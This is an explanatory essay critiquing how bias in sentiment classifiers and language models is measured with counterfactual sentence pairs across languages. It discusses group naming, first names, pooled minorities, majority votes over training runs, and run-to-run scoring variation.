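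Artificial sentences can still be a reasonable guide to real text. In the large audit of politicians, countries and companies, bias scores from artificial sentences mostly tracked those from real ones. But that audit used about a thousand sentences for each task rather than eleven templates.

### "Him" and "the Turkish man"

The words for the groups can also create a pattern. In the German race test, *ihm* (him) becomes *dem Türken* (the Turkish man). This swap replaces a pronoun with a noun phrase and adds information about the person's origin, although Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues write that they change only one word in a pair. The product reviews used to train a classifier probably contain *ihm* very often and *Türken* rarely. If the classifier lowers the score for any unfamiliar noun, the pair falls in the lower triangle whatever the noun means.

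The researchers left the majority group unnamed on the advice of an earlier critique, *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021). In it, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues looked for faults in about 100 tests from each of four collections of paired sentences that test for stereotypes. Depending on the type of test, between 0 and 58 per cent had no faults. Some tests named a group that people usually leave unnamed, such as a *straight man* who drew his gun. Others compared groups of different kinds, such as *lawyers* and *black people*.

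None of the four collections measures sentiment, though Blodgett and colleagues expect similar faults "wherever contrastive pairs are constructed". Templates avoid the simplest faults, such as spelling mistakes or several changes in one pair. Naming the groups has no clean solution, because Blodgett and colleagues note that a good comparison may have to name both, which produces sentences that people seldom write. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues chose natural sentences and accepted the extra difference.

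A researcher can measure that difference by adding a nationality that is not a common target of prejudice in Germany, such as *dem Schweden* (the Swedish man). Suppose all shifts are one point and each comparison has 1,000 pairs:

| Comparison | Lower triangle | Upper triangle | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ihm* and *dem Türken* | 200 | 40 | 0.16 |
| *ihm* and *dem Schweden* | 150 | 40 | 0.11 |

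If both comparisons use the same sentences, the mean gap between the Swedish and Turkish versions is 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.05. About two thirds of the apparent bias against Turks would then come from naming a nationality at all. That part could still harm minorities if reviewers mention origin mainly when writing about them, because the classifier would then lower their scores most often.

Naming only one group in each pair cannot explain all the racial bias in the 2023 studies. In the Spanish test, both sentences in each pair contain a first name, and the multilingual classifier trained on English reviews still scored the sentences with migrant names lower on average.

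### What a first name reveals

Using personal names avoids the problem of naming only one group, but it introduces other differences. Blodgett and colleagues criticise a pair that uses *Julius* and *Tom* to stand for two races, because nobody has tested whether such names represent the groups reliably or are otherwise comparable. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues agree, and add that a name can indicate gender, class, birthplace and period of birth at once. They therefore used group names instead in German and Japanese. They consider group names the most precise option, even though words such as *Turk* mix race with country of origin.

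They made an exception for Spanish, relying partly on a 2013 study of the prestige and stigma of 60 first names among 40 people with higher education. The researchers concede that the names partly reflect social class and call this acceptable for their purposes. It is acceptable for testing whether a classifier treats some people's names worse, but a lower score for a migrant name doesn't show that the classifier is reacting to migration.

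How common a name is may also matter. Bhetwal and colleagues estimated the effect of each attribute while allowing for the others. Moving the more popular name to second place multiplied the odds that a model would choose the second name by between 1.04 and 3.20, depending on the model. Moving the name more typical of white people to second place multiplied those odds by between 0.88 and 1.47. If sentiment classifiers react to popularity in a similar way, a score difference caused by popularity could look like racial bias in a test that pairs common majority names with rare minority names.

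A table of names also depends on how the names are paired. Suppose that, in one sentence, two majority names score 3 and 2, and two minority names do too. Pairing equal scores puts both pairs on the diagonal, while pairing unequal scores puts one pair above it and one below. The mean gap is zero either way, but the flip rate rises from 0 to 100 per cent. With ten names in each group, there are more than 3.6 million possible pairings. A researcher can avoid choosing one by comparing every majority name with every minority name. Pairing majority names with each other can also show how much scores vary within a group.

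### Sixteen minorities in one table

The German race table combines 16 minorities, and the Japanese one combines four groups. Pooling gives each table more pairs but hides which groups the classifier scores lower.

Suppose a German test has 100 pairs for each of 16 minorities. One classifier moves ten pairs for every minority from neutral to negative. Another moves 80 pairs for Roma, 80 for Sinti and none for the rest. Both put 160 pairs in the same cell, so their tables are identical. A developer should look for a general reaction to minority names in the first classifier and for a problem with two particular words in the second. Opposite effects can also cancel out. If a classifier lowers 50 scores for Syrians and raises 50 for Poles by the same amount, the mean gap is zero.

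Pooling also gives more weight to groups with more sentences. The published size of the German test, 5,236, could count either sentences or pairs. Neither that number nor half of it divides evenly by 16, so the groups cannot all be the same size.

Another problem arises if the same unmarked sentence is paired with every minority version. Suppose the classifier wrongly scores *Das Gespräch mit ihm war irritierend* (the conversation with him was irritating) as very positive and correctly scores all 16 minority versions as negative. That one mistake puts 16 pairs in the bottom row. This could explain the "bottom row" that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe for the German outlier, even if the classifier did not react to the minority words. Anyone with the individual scores could check by counting the different unmarked sentences in that row.

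Researchers could show whether the bias is general without printing 16 grids. They could list, on one line for each minority, the number of pairs, the counts in the two triangles and the mean gap.

### Five training runs and one vote

Chance affects a BERT classifier before it scores any test sentences, because training starts with random numbers in its final layer and different starting numbers lead to slightly different classifiers. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias varied between runs that were equally accurate on reviews, so they took a majority vote of five runs.

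The vote makes the result less dependent on one lucky or unlucky run, but it can also make bias look smaller. Suppose all five classifiers score every privileged sentence as neutral. Each scores 20 per cent of the minoritised sentences as negative and the rest as neutral, but which sentences these are varies at random between runs. Every classifier then has a mean gap of 0.20. The vote lowers a sentence only if at least three classifiers do:

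$$\binom{5}{3}0.2^3\,0.8^2+\binom{5}{4}0.2^4\,0.8+0.2^5\approx 0.058$$

The mean gap of the vote is therefore about 0.06, which is inside the 3 per cent band of 0.12, although each of the five classifiers is outside it. A company that uses only one of them would get more than three times the published bias. The vote can also increase the gap, because if four in five classifiers lower the score of a certain kind of sentence, the vote nearly always does too. With five classes, there may be no majority, for example if two runs choose neutral, two negative and one positive.

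The vote may also explain some of BERT's advantage over the word-count classifiers in the published tables. Training a linear support vector machine involves little randomness, so five runs on the same reviews should make nearly the same mistakes, and voting will remove few of them. BERT's mistakes vary more between runs, so voting can remove more. Comparing single runs of each would show whether the vote contributed to the advantage.

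The caption for the second study's confidence intervals suggests that they describe variation between sentence pairs. If so, they don't show how much the mean gap varies between runs of the same model. If two models have mean gaps of 0.05 and 0.15, a reader needs to know whether five runs of the same model typically differ by 0.02 or by 0.20. Reporting the mean gap for each run would show this, but it would still leave out some variation because all five runs start from the same pre-trained BERT.

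### Scoring the same sentence twice

A language model such as GPT can give different answers to the same text because it normally picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it calculates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most probable word. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeating the test even at zero, because rounding errors or an unannounced update can still change the answer.

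The natural control is to score each privileged sentence twice, with the same instructions and settings, and put the first score in the rows and the second in the columns. No group word has changed, so every discordant pair comes from variation in the model's scoring. The researcher has to switch off caching, because it returns a stored answer for repeated text and makes the model look perfectly consistent.

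*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) provides the counts for such a table, though not for sentiment. GPT-5.4 decided twice which of 1,131 records to keep for a literature review:

| | Second run keeps | Second run does not keep |
|---|---|---|
| First run keeps | 454 | 39 |
| First run does not keep | 55 | 583 |

The decisions differed for 94 records, or 8.3 per cent. These split 39 to 55, which is not significant in a sign test (*z* of about 1.65). If the second run had used a different name or pronoun, a researcher might have attributed all 94 differences to the change of group.

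Random variation should be about equally common in both directions. If the two answers are drawn independently from the same probabilities, neutral followed by negative is exactly as likely as negative followed by neutral. This variation raises the flip rate but does not systematically put more pairs in one triangle of the matrix than in the other.

Suppose a language model scores 1,000 counterfactual pairs, and 90 fall in the lower triangle and 60 in the upper. Scoring the privileged sentences twice puts 61 in the lower triangle and 59 in the upper. The flip rate of 15 per cent is weak evidence that the group word affects the scores, because the rate is 12 per cent without any change of group. The difference between the triangles is more informative, as the sign test gives a *z* of 2.4 for the counterfactual pairs and 0.2 for the repeats. This suggests a real but small bias against the minoritised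 group.

For sentiment, repeated answers agree more often than in that example. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran the same financial texts through three OpenAI models 50 times over 50 days. Fleiss' kappa for sentiment was above 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Megahed, Chen and colleagues had 14 language models each classify 1,350 financial news articles five times. The models gave the same answer all five times for 90 to 98 per cent of the articles.

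Both studies used broad sentiment labels, and a finer scale leaves more room for small changes. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to predict baseball fans' ratings of their day, from 0 to 10, based on about 10,000 comments. Across three runs, 87 per cent of the predicted ratings were identical and 99.9 per cent were within one point. The researchers work for a company whose platform ran the test, but the result is plausible. In a table of repeated scores, nearly all the discordant pairs would be right beside the diagonal. A four-point difference between counterfactual sentences would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, but a one-point difference could easily be due to it.

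None of these studies used counterfactual pairs, so their rates can't replace a control run on the sentences being tested. The score of a short sentence on the border between neutral and negative may vary much more than that of a clearly positive news article.

Combining several answers by vote reduces the variation, and Wang and Wang found that most of the improvement came from the first three to five runs. But users who ask the model only once will still get that variation, as they would with a model trained only once.

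Repeating a test on one model also doesn't show whether other models would produce the same table, even if the answers are very stable. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models score 1,946 company earnings calls, with the temperature at zero. The models agreed more on sentiment than on any other measure, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, but only 74 per cent of the variation in scores was common to all seven. The rest arose because some models were generally more positive or negative than others, or scored particular calls differently.

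### Tables from different languages

*Bias Beyond English* concludes that sentiment classifiers are less biased in English than in the other four languages when the type of model, the amount of training data and the kind of review are the same, but the tables still differ in many other ways.

The English race test relies on first names. A classifier that has not learned to connect a name with African Americans may score the two sentences the same and look unbiased, even though it might react strongly to a sentence that states the person's race. The lower racial bias in English may therefore be partly because names are a weaker signal of race.

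The gender tests are easier to compare across languages because all five compare male and female words, but the templates and the number of emotion words still differ. A classifier may also be more accurate in some languages than others. BERT graded Chinese reviews less accurately than English ones, so we might expect more errors of every kind in the Chinese tables.

The pre-training text of the single-language models also differs between languages. Within one language, that text stays fixed, and every model gets the same test sentences.

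The researchers applied the same multilingual classifier, trained on English reviews, to all five languages, so any difference between its Japanese and German tables can't come from different training. It could still come from the sentences, the choice of minorities or how well the classifier works in each language.

A fairer comparison would use the same group words and emotion words, translated into every language, and name both groups in every pair. Some differences would remain, because a word such as *gaijin* is more negative than *foreigner*.
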